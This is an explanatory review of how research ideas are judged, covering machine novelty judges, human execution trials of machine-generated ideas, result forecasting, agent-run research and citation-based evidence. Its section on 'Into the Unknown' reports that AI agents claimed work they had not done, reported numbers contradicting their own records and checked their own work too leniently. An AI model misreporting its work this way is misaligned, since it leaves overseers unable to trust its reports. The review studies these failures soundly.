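The researchers also ran a comparison that needs no labels, asking the six judges whether Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the more novel ideas, and likewise for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1. Changing the wording of the instructions altered between 13% and 56% of a judge's verdicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus's ideas won 38% of the pairs under the standard instructions and 67% under the wording about reviewers. Ties don't count as wins, so the 38% doesn't mean that Opus lost more pairs than it won, but someone could still choose the wording that made a new system look best. The win rates from the GPT judges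 were steadier in this comparison, moving by no more than about 7 points.

### More searching and thinking helped little

When the team gave each judge the abstracts of five related papers, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the mixed pairs rose from 63.0% to 78.6%, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at 86.4%.

To see why searching didn't help more, the researchers read ten cases in which it had turned GPT-5.4's correct verdict into a wrong one. Sometimes the judge matched each part of a new combination to a different paper and dismissed the whole, although reviewers had praised the combination. In other cases, reading the papers led the judge to overrate an idea's novelty. Before the search, it had correctly described a machine-generated idea about taste and smell as a broad mixture of known components. After reading five papers, none of which contained the whole mixture, it called the idea novel.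 The judge was instructed to assess novelty relative to the supplied papers, which probably encouraged this mistake.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. Switching from high to low reasoning effort reduced scores by at most 7 points, and GPT-5.4 got better at judging single ideas when it reasoned less.

For single ideas, the study measures accuracy with macro-F1, which combines two kinds of success. Precision is the share of the judge's "novel" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the novel ideas that it finds. Then

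F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of this score for "novel" and the same score for "not novel". A perfect judge scores 1.

The next table compares simple instructions with two purpose-built novelty checkers, all using Claude Opus 4.6. One is the Idea Novelty Checker described in the previous section. The other, from the AI Scientist, searches the literature repeatedly until it reaches a verdict.

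| Judge | Macro-F1, human ideas only | Macro-F1, human and machine ideas | Cost for the 308 mixed ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions, low reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.85 | $2.59 |
| Simple instructions, high reasoning effort | 0.81 | 0.89 | $14.74 |
| Simple instructions and five related abstracts | 0.80 | 0.89 | $25.19 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 0.56 | 0.64 | $30.66 |
| AI Scientist's checker | 0.65 | 0.77 | $82.05 |

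Both checkers did worse than the cheapest simple judge. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* had reported that the Idea Novelty Checker matched experts slightly better than its rivals in a test by its developers. Four of the checker's six developers also worked on the new study, so they had no obvious reason to make the checker look bad.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the Idea Novelty Checker, which was designed to count an idea as novel if it differs from each earlier paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation. The new study's standard is stricter, because the idea must be novel enough for a leading conference. On the human ideas, the checker had an F1 of 0.71 for "novel" but only 0.41 for "not novel", so it was probably labeling too many ideas novel, as expected from its looser standard.

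The newest judge in the study was GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web without limit and reason at length. It scored 0.78 on the mixed ideas, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6, at ten times the cost. The study compared it only with other models, so we can't tell whether searching raised or lowered its score.

### Scores that stay near the middle

Another problem is that judges that score ideas on a longer scale may agree only weakly with scientists. Bao and colleagues had thousands of scientists rate machine hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, then gave the same rating instructions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. None of the models' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings for novelty, feasibility or probability.

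Part of the shortfall comes from the scientists' ratings, which have a random part that even a perfect judge can't predict. If one rating has reliability r, no judge can expect a correlation with it above √r. Bao and colleagues had no repeated ratings to calculate r from, but if it were 0.3, which is typical of better grant reviews, the limit would be about 0.55. A correlation of 0.35 is poor, but it may be 0.2 below the best possible result rather than 0.65.

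The models also gave most hypotheses scores a little above the middle of the nine-point scale. They rarely gave very low scores, whereas the scientists often did. Explicitly encouraging the models to give extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

Bunched scores are little help in choosing between two ideas. The researchers converted the models' ratings into choices for 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which the scientist had preferred one. For novelty, the models matched the scientist's choice only 30% to 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because they often gave both hypotheses the same score and ties counted as failures. When asked to compare the hypotheses directly, the models matched 53% to 61% of the choices, but their answers changed when the researchers replaced "Is A better than B?" with the equivalent "Is B worse than A?"

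Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, also found that models tended not to use the ends of the scale. They built a test called RINoBench from 1,381 ideas in papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, keeping only papers whose reviewers had roughly agreed about novelty. They converted the reviewers' scores into a scale from 1 (everything exists in earlier work) to 5 (highly innovative). Seven models scored 277 of these ideas, using the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers.

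The best model, GPT-5, had a macro-F1 of 0.17 over the five scores. Random guessing in proportion to how common each score was would get about 0.20. None of the models identified any of the 15 ideas that deserved a 1. On average, the models' scores were off by 0.93 to 1.04 points. Giving every idea a 3 would have produced an average error of 0.86.

Yet the models' reasons resembled the reviewers'. GPT-5's reasons covered about 90% of the points reviewers had made about what was already known, and 86% of their points about what was new. The idea or the related papers supported almost everything in them.

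This resemblance is less impressive than it sounds. One language model merged the reviewers' comments into a single explanation, and another decided whether GPT-5's points matched it. Schopf and Färber also dropped ideas if the reviewers' arguments relied on papers the models wouldn't see. GPT-5 made many more points than the reviewers, which made it easier to cover theirs.

Still, two judges could share reasons and reach different verdicts. Both might find that the discharge-summary idea takes its mechanism from Chain-of-Verification and that its medical setting is new. One could then score it 2 because the method is old, and the other 4 because nobody had applied it to medication errors. Good reasons help someone check an idea, but they don't show that the score is right.

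### Do machine judges prefer machine ideas?

Bao's team also had two of the models rate both the authors' own hypotheses and machine-generated ones for 5,000 scientific puzzles. The models rated each group separately and saw only the puzzle and its background.

| Average novelty score, out of 9 | Authors' hypotheses | Machine hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.20 | 7.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.36 | 6.67 |

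For feasibility and probability, the authors' hypotheses scored only 2% to 4% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in novelty doesn't prove that the judges were biased, because the scientists in the survey never rated their own hypotheses for comparison. The machine hypotheses might have been more novel, as human experts judged the machine ideas to be in the 2024 blind trial. But the two judges disagreed greatly about the size of the gap, so at least one of them was badly wrong.

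Sinhahajari and colleagues provide better evidence of a problem because they compared machine judgments with human ones. Their machine judges gave high novelty scores to research questions written by language models, and preferred them to questions based on published papers. Human experts preferred the questions based on papers, partly because many of the machine-written questions were too narrow.

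A narrow question can easily seem novel. A search might find no earlier paper on whether the discharge-summary check reduces errors in blood-thinner doses for patients over 80 who leave hospital at a weekend, but that question adds almost nothing to the general one. A judge that looks only for an exact match will reward a model for adding conditions.

Not every judge shows this preference. Under the standard instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the human idea in 86% of mixed pairs. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the human idea more often than its own, and declared a tie in about a third of pairs. But when Sternlicht's team removed the warnings against crediting trivial combinations, every judge became less accurate on the mixed pairs. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 39.6% to 18.2%, mostly because it declared more ties. Machine ideas often combine existing methods, so a judge without these warnings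 may overrate them.

Writing style can also affect a machine judge. Kousha and Thelwall found in *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* that, for health and life science articles, long words and sentences correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's scores than with the articles' quality scores. In a later study, *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026), they searched 98,820 abstracts from the UK's national research assessment for 282 phrases that claim novelty. The abstracts with at least one such phrase, about 17.5% of the total, had higher average ChatGPT scores in all four of the assessment's broad subject groups, and the difference was largest for originality.

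Neither study shows that the wording caused the higher scores. Authors with an original result have more reason to call it new, so a judge that ignored the phrases might still give those abstracts higher scores. Someone could test this by adding the phrases to half of a set of abstracts, removing them from the other half, and scoring each abstract before and after the change. Until then, it would be sensible to delete claims such as "the first method to" from ideas before a machine judges them.

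### The case for machine judges

The strongest argument for machine judges is their low cost. At the prices in Sternlicht's study, Claude Opus 4.6 with low reasoning effort can judge an idea three times for less than one cent in total. At that rate, judging all 4,000 ideas that Si and colleagues' system wrote on one topic would cost about $34, compared with the $25 they paid for a single expert review.

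Even a weak judge can be useful at this price, because using one to choose among many ideas is still better than picking an idea at random, as the calculation for the blind trial showed. But a judge doesn't help if it just ranks ideas by the length of their words.

Thelwall and Yang (2025) report in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* that, in most fields, ChatGPT's quality scores for journal articles follow human judgments more closely than some citation-based measures do. However, a research idea, unlike a journal article, has no results for the model to assess.

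Developers can also train a judge on people's preferences. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that accounted for the gap between the ratings. They gave the judge the scientist's own hypotheses to show that person's point of view.

| Share of scientists' choices predicted | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
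|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained for biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Model trained for social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best of three ready-made preference models | 51% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The researchers report that their models beat the strongest existing ones by up to 27% in relative terms, and by 14 percentage points on average. The 27% comes from a comparison with models that score each hypothesis separately. The advantage was much smaller against o4-mini Deep Research when it compared two hypotheses directly. A single version trained on all fields predicted 62% to 63% of choices about novelty, depending on the field, compared with 61% for o4-mini. An advantage of the trained model is that it gives each hypothesis a score, so its choice doesn't depend on how someone words the comparison.

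Bao and colleagues also say that their models exceed the 61% agreement they report between human reviewers. That figure comes from 26,731 conference submissions, whose reviewers scored whole papers. The trained model instead predicted one scientist's choices between short hypotheses, with that scientist's own ideas as a clue. Nobody knows how often a second scientist would have made the same choices.

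### What does agreement with reviewers prove?

Matching reviewers more often than they match each other sounds like superhuman judgment, but it is easier than it seems. Suppose that every pair of ideas has a correct verdict and that each reviewer independently finds it with probability q. Two reviewers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two reviewers agree 61% of the time, the probability q that a reviewer is right is about 0.73, so a perfect judge would match a single reviewer 73% of the time. A judge that matched reviewers 65% of the time would find the correct verdict in about 82% of pairs, more often than a typical reviewer. Low agreement between reviewers therefore limits the score a judge can get, and a good judge may get only a modest one.

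This calculation assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent. If most reviewers have missed the earlier method, Chain-of-Verification, a judge trained on their verdicts will learn to rate the discharge-summary idea as new. Copying this mistake will raise its agreement with the reviewers, so it will score higher than a judge that correctly rates the idea as old.

Sternlicht's team reduced this problem by using only papers on which reviewers didn't contradict each other. This makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier than real use. Claude Opus 4.6 told the most praised papers from the most criticised ones about four times out of five, but that is weak evidence that it can rank ten ideas that are all fairly good.

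Most of these results also come from models that have since been replaced. Bao and colleagues used judges from 2025, the newest model in RINoBench was GPT-5, and ChatGPT's scores for novelty phrases came from GPT-5 mini and two older models. Even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer the strongest models available. The low scores therefore don't show what a current judge can do, but a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. With standard instructions, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.1 on the mixed pairs but worse on single human ideas (macro-F1 of 0.67 versus 0.75).

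Anyone using a current model as a judge has to test it on the kind of ideas it will judge. A useful test set would mix human and machine ideas and include some disguised copies of earlier papers, because their lack of novelty doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. Asking each question in two or three wordings costs a few cents more, and a person should decide whenever the verdict on an idea changes with the wording.

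## Carrying out the ideas and judging the results

Even the best judge can't tell from a written proposal whether its method works, so someone has to run the study. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers carry out 43 ideas from the 2024 blind trial, in which experts had rated machine ideas as more novel than human ones.

Sixty-six researchers joined the study, said which topics they preferred, and were each randomly assigned an idea on one of those topics without being told its source. Forty-three finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with machine ideas. They had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. Then 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and their code.

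| Average score out of 10 | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| Change | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| Machine ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Machine ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| Change | −1.05 | −1.76 | −1.88 | −1.98 |

Neither group did well. On the review form, an overall score of 4 means "OK but not good enough" for a major AI conference, and a 3 means a clear rejection.

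### The machine ideas lost their lead

The scores of the machine ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four scales, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025 when each idea is counted only once.

The machine ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ideas on every scale, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score are statistically significant if every review counts separately, but none is if each idea counts once. Judging by the published p-value, the true difference in effectiveness could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 points in favour of the human ideas to 0.4 points in favour of the machine ideas.

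One finding can be solid and the other shaky because the first includes the lead that the machine ideas started with:

difference between the falls = machine ideas' lead before + machine ideas' deficit after

For excitement, the difference is 1.25 + 0.59 = 1.84 points, about two-thirds of which is the original lead. The study therefore gives good evidence that the lead disappeared, but not that researchers' ideas produce better projects.

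Scores given before execution also did little to predict which projects would turn out well. Among the machine ideas, the correlation between scores before and after execution was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.02 for novelty and −0.32 for excitement. Among the human ideas, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.21. Reviews are noisy, and if a single review has a reliability of 0.3, the highest correlation we could expect is about 0.57. The samples are also small. With 24 ideas, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the ratings might still be moderately useful predictors.

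### What reviewers noticed in the finished projects

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a machine-generated idea for reducing social bias would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that otherwise there might be no paper. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and one gave a low score to a machine-generated idea named "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did little better than asking the model for empathy.

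They also found faults that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with established methods and high computing costs. An author can promise "strong baselines" in a proposal without choosing any, but once someone has run the experiments, a reviewer can see whether the method beat only the simplest alternatives.

Six of the 24 machine ideas involved having people, such as native speakers or experts, rate the results, but the researchers used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change. The plan to use native speakers was a major reason one of the six had scored high on excitement, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that it had no human ratings. But when the team left out all six ideas, the machine ideas' scores still fell by about as much.

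The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment doesn't make its method less new. The second group of reviewers may have recognised more prior work once they saw the method in detail. They also had to count papers published up to December 2024, about five months past the first group's cutoff. Or they may have given an idea a lower novelty score because its results were disappointing. Ideas that lost more points for effectiveness also tended to lose more for novelty (a correlation of 0.43), which fits this last explanation but doesn't prove it.

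### Other explanations for the gap

Regression to the mean could account for part of the difference. An unusually high score is often partly luck, so a second score for the same idea will tend to be lower. A fall would have been almost certain if the team had carried out only the top-rated machine ideas. The team chose ideas at random, but the machine ideas it drew happened to have higher early scores than usual. Machine ideas led human ones on expected effectiveness by only 0.3 to 0.4 points in the full 2024 trial, but by 1.17 among the ideas that researchers carried out.

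If that extra lead was all luck, it would explain about 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the falls in effectiveness. By a similar calculation, luck would explain at most about half of the difference for overall score and a third for excitement. Regression to the mean explains almost none of the difference for novelty, because the machine ideas' lead was about the same in both samples.

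The two stages also had mostly different reviewers. A harsher second panel would have lowered the scores of human and machine ideas alike, so harshness can't explain why one group's scores fell further. The larger drop could instead come from a preference that affected only the first panel's scores. For example, the extra length of the machine proposals might have impressed the first reviewers. People wrote all the finished papers, so the machine ideas would have lost that advantage and seemed to get worse.

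The rule against changing the method, but not the experiments, could have biased the comparison in either direction. Researchers normally try to fix a method that fails, but these participants had to carry on with it. If the machine ideas had more easily fixed faults than the human ideas, the gap would have been smaller in a normal project. But participants could repair the experiments. One machine idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and another proposed a comparison that was impossible with the models available. Repairs like these may have hidden how poor some of the original plans were.

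The ideas were assigned at random, but with 43 people the two groups still differed somewhat. Those who received machine ideas had published more papers (a median of 11, against 5) and knew their topics slightly better, but they spent less time on the work, an average of 94 hours against 113. They may have made less effort, or a clearly failing project may take less time to finish. Reviewers gave the two groups' code the same average score and found it about equally faithful to the original ideas, so the quality of the work was probably similar.

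About a third of the recruits never finished, nearly always for personal reasons. One project ended because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent much of the method. If recruits were quicker to abandon bad ideas, and more of the bad ideas came from the machine, the true gap between human and machine ideas is larger than the measured one.

The most important limit is that all the machine ideas came from a 2024 model. They also all concerned prompting. Ideas from current models may hold up better, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a review from September 2026, found no later results for this kind of test.

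### Can anyone predict the results?

Carrying out one idea took about 100 hours, so a good forecast of the results would save a lot of work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts or language models could make such forecasts. They collected pairs of methods that had been compared in the same published paper and described each method without its results. Forecasters had to predict which method had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests for comparing methods).

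The team recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics in language technology, and gave them 45 pairs. The experts' majority verdict was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), about the rate expected by chance. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with the agreement between conference reviewers, but five people guessing at random would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic after seeing the answers raised the score only to 60%.

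The team also trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of related papers. It was right for 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), only seven more than the experts, so its lead could easily be luck. Its 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that results are partly predictable. In every test pair, at least one method had appeared after the model's training cutoff. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing method's description made little difference, although the model was slightly biased towards longer descriptions.

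Models without this training scored about 50%, which the team describes as no better than guessing. However, the team asked each model twice, with the order of the methods reversed, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Random answers would therefore score only 25%, while consistent answers unrelated to which method works better would score 50%. The untrained models may have had a slight ability to predict which methods work, but we can't tell from this score.

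For the hardest test, Wen and colleagues used unpublished ideas from the 2024 trial that researchers had since carried out. They paired each idea with the existing method it was supposed to beat. The trained model picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 78%, so it may have done no better than chance. Always picking the existing method might also do well, since it would have scored 67% if two-thirds of the new ideas had lost.

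These forecasts also cover only benchmark performance. A method can get the best score on every benchmark and still be trivial or already known. A laboratory could reasonably use a forecaster that is right two-thirds of the time to choose which of two ideas to try first, but it shouldn't use one to rule out an idea permanently.

### Research that machines carry out themselves

AI agents can now run experiments and write papers as well as propose ideas. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint from November 2026, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues had 936 agents work for 12 weeks on behalf of 35 laboratories, producing 936 studies, mostly experiments on fairly small language models. People chose the research topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, according to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026).

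The researchers compared 202 of these studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models judged the papers without being told who wrote them. They scored the agents' studies about 2 points out of 10 higher for experimental rigour and for claiming no more than the evidence supported. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory to join, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

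Differences of 0.3 or 0.4 points in machine judges' scores are weak evidence. The same project tested 21 setups in which a model judged a paper only from its text, and all of them failed a basic check that used text with the words scrambled. The two Gemini judges also read only the text, so they may have had the same problem.

The gap was much larger in a comparison within one field. The team compared 125 agent studies on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) with 166 papers on the subject from major conferences. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or problem, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A solution that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies.

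This comparison is unfair to the agents because conferences prefer papers with new methods and good results, while the agents' studies were not selected this way. Agents also earned as much credit for negative results as for positive ones. We would therefore expect a gap even if the agents were as inventive as people, though perhaps not one this large.

A finished paper can still be a poor test of its idea. An agent wrote programs to test 276 criticisms of the studies and ran them on the original data. Maier reports that 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned the study's main conclusion. Another agent withdrew its own study after finding that the answers to a benchmark had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant. Reviewers who read only the paper could have praised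 an idea that hadn't worked.

### When scientists supply the ideas

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could carry out ideas from people. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and listed the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15, with internet access and no time limit. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5; GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra; and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

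None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the conditions on integrity. In 90 submissions, the paper didn't match its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best on integrity, with 11 of its 15 submissions passing. The researchers also read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. For example, Claude Fable 5 built a checker from an incomplete list of experiments, so the checker reported that every run was complete when four were missing.

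The zero makes the agents look worse than they were, because a submission failed if it missed a single condition. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each of 30 independent conditions has only a 21% chance of meeting all of them. Many failures also involved paperwork. While 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, 128 lacked required files or records. If meeting at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success had been enough, four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 submissions would have passed. Lee and colleagues report no attempts by human researchers, so we don't know how often a good postdoc would have passed.

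Another weakness was that GPT-6 Astra judged all the submissions, including its own, using lists of conditions that Claude Opus 5 had drafted and the scientists had edited. It judged each submission four times, which reduces random errors but not any preference for its own work. Such a preference might have helped GPT-6 Astra to first place, but it could not have produced the zero.

Human experts reached a similar verdict in a much smaller test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers reviewed agents' attempts at the same research questions. They scored the attempts 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections, and criticized the poorly motivated experiments, lack of a new contribution and unreadable prose. Two cases can't establish much, and people who have already answered a question may expect others to approach it their way.

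In the 2025 study, people carried out machine ideas, so its results are some evidence about the ideas. In *Into the Unknown*, AI agents carried out ideas that scientists considered worth publishing if done well, so the failures are evidence about the agents and hardly any evidence against the scientists' ideas. When one system both proposes and tests an idea, a weak paper could be due to the idea or to how the system tested it.

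### What a result costs

Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid each participant $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and paid reviewers $50 per review. That comes to about $2,900 per idea before computing costs, compared with $25 for one review of a proposal. Carrying out all 200 or so distinct ideas that the 2024 system produced on one topic would take about 20,000 hours and cost more than half a million dollars.

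Automation could greatly reduce the effort of carrying out some ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that writes the code for many ideas and runs the experiments in parallel. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the system successfully ran more than 90% of the ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 proposed for improving the first stage of training a language model. But an idea can be run without being tested properly, as the leaked benchmark answers showed.

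Automation also works best when an experiment needs only code and computer chips and produces a clear score. The discharge-summary idea would still need patient records and pharmacists to count the errors. Judging ideas by one score can narrow their range. When Si and colleagues used the results to train the model that proposed the ideas, its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because it had converged on simple ones.

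### Why one failure doesn't refute an idea

Suppose the student tests the discharge-summary idea and finds no significant reduction in medication errors. The checking procedure may be useless, the model may have written poor questions, or the hospital's records may have been incomplete.

The study may have been too small. If the check really cuts the share of summaries with an error from 20% to 10%, a trial with 50 summaries in each group has less than a one in three chance of producing a statistically significant result. For an 80% chance, the student would need about 200 summaries in each group. Agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* often overlooked this possibility. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated the result as proof that no effect existed.

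A failure should still lower our confidence. Suppose the idea has a 30% chance of being sound. If it is sound, a study has a 70% chance of succeeding, and if it isn't, the study still has a 10% chance of seeming to succeed. After one failure, the chance that the idea is sound is

0.3 × 0.3 ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5%

After a second, independent failure, it is about 4.5%. Two attempts with the same weak model or the same incomplete records aren't independent, so we would learn much less from the second.

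Good study design can help researchers explain a failed result. For example, the student could add known dose errors to some of the drafts. If the check misses most of them, either the procedure or the student's implementation of it is at fault. If the check catches them but the trial still finds no benefit, real errors may be too rare for a trial of that size to show one, or they may already be in the patient records, so comparing the draft with the record would not reveal them.

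Giving the idea to a second team would also help to show whether a poor result came from the idea or from how it was carried out. In the 2025 study, only one researcher carried out each idea. That was sensible for comparing two groups of ideas, because it allowed more ideas to be tested and so made the averages more reliable, but a low score for any one project may have been due to the researcher's work rather than the idea.

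## Publications and citations as later evidence

Other researchers decide whether to publish, cite or build on a finished study. Their decisions come too late to help choose the idea, but they can show whether early judgments of it were right.

Acceptance means that a few reviewers thought the finished paper was good enough for one journal or conference. A second committee might well have decided otherwise, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. A citation means that a later author had some reason to mention the paper, who may have built on its method, listed it as background, or cited it as an example of what not to do.

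### What else drives a citation count

Citation counts depend heavily on the size and habits of a field. Suppose the discharge-summary study appears in a hospital pharmacy journal and collects 12 citations in three years, while a paper on checking chatbot answers collects 60. The usual correction, used for example in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (2025), is

normalised citations = citations ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year

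If the averages are 4 in hospital pharmacy and 60 in AI, the discharge-summary study scores 3 and the second paper scores 1. But if a librarian classed the discharge-summary study as AI research, it would score 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2, so the result can depend on the choice of category.

Dividing by the average also corrects for age, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. It doesn't correct for fame, venue or execution. Papers from well-known laboratories or at leading conferences have more readers from the first day. A careful study with free software will attract users that a careless study of the same idea would not.

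Language models now influence citations too, because many authors use them to find references. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tested what models cite when given real titles and abstracts with invented author names, shuffled dates and no citation counts. Every model concentrated its citations on a few papers far more than chance would produce, and never cited some papers despite dozens of opportunities. When experts were given the same lists, the concentration of their citations stayed within the range expected by chance. Fame can't explain the models' choices, so something about the titles and abstracts must have influenced them. If authors rely on such suggestions, a paper's citation count will partly measure how readily language models cite it because of its title and abstract.

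### Grant scores and later citations

The largest tests of whether early scores predict later impact use NIH grants. The NIH converts its panels' scores into percentiles, where 0 is best, and funds applications mostly in that order until the money runs out. In 2015, two economists published an analysis of 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years and the citations those papers had received by 2013.

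Grants with scores one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) led to 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1% of their year. These figures compare grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, and adjust for the applicants' publications, previous grants and institutions. Without the adjustment for applicants, the citation gap was about 20%, so roughly a quarter of it reflected facts available in a CV. The rest suggests that reviewers learned something from the proposals, although they may also have known things about the applicants that the adjustment didn't cover.

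Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more negative conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

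The two results are compatible. In the reanalysis, each percentile point corresponded to a difference of 9.6 citations, so grants ten points apart differed by 96 citations on average. But a typical grant's count differed from the prediction by about 600, so a difference of 96 is nearly useless for choosing between two grants, even though it is easy to detect across 100,000.

### Why leaving out rejected applications matters

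Both analyses cover only funded grants. This is sensible because money helps people produce papers, so comparing funded with unfunded applicants would confuse the effect of the money with the quality of the proposal. But it also makes the scores seem less predictive than they would be across all applications.

A standard formula estimates the size of this effect. If the score and the outcome have a correlation of ρ among all applications, the correlation r among the selected ones is

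r = ρ × u ÷ √(1 − ρ² + ρ² × u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of the scores in the selected group divided by that of the whole group. Percentiles from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. The standard deviation in Fang and colleagues' sample was about 5.6, so u is about 0.19. They found a correlation of about 0.09 in absolute value, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.4, high enough for a judge's scores to be useful.

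The formula assumes that the same straight-line relationship holds for the rejected applications, which no one can check with these data. The economists found that the relationship was steeper among the best scores than among scores between 20 and 30, so 0.4 is probably too high.

Scores may help a funder separate an application at the 10th percentile from one at the 70th quite well, but they are little help in judging whether the 8th is better than the 15th. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could simply identify the top 20%, and the NIH could then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. A lottery across the whole top 20% would waste some information, though, because in their own analysis, grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest.

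Fang and colleagues also warn that differences in grant dates could create a false correlation between scores and citations. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while tougher competition improved the scores of funded grants. This objection hardly applies to the 2015 estimates, which compared grants within the same year, but it could affect the reanalysis, which didn't adjust for the year.

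Neither study tests judgments of ideas alone. NIH reviewers also rate the investigator and the laboratory, and a paper that acknowledges a grant may not be about the idea in the proposal.

### What happened to the NeurIPS papers of 2014

Cortes and Lawrence did a similar check on finished papers. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they looked up the citations of all 414 accepted papers. They also searched for the 1,264 rejected ones and found 680, of which 427 had appeared at other conferences or in journals. To stop a few highly cited papers from dominating the results, they used the logarithm of the citation count, so that going from 9 citations to 99 counts as much as going from 99 to 999.

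| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Accepted | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Overall quality | Rejected | 0.22 |
| Potential for major impact (yes or no) | Accepted | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence in the review | Accepted | 0.25 |

They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Selection partly explains this too, because the conference chose the accepted papers largely by their quality scores. Still, the reviewers made some serious mistakes. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

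The correlation of 0.22 for rejected papers leaves out the 584 that the search didn't find. If authors had abandoned most of those, and they mainly had low scores, the true correlation would be higher.

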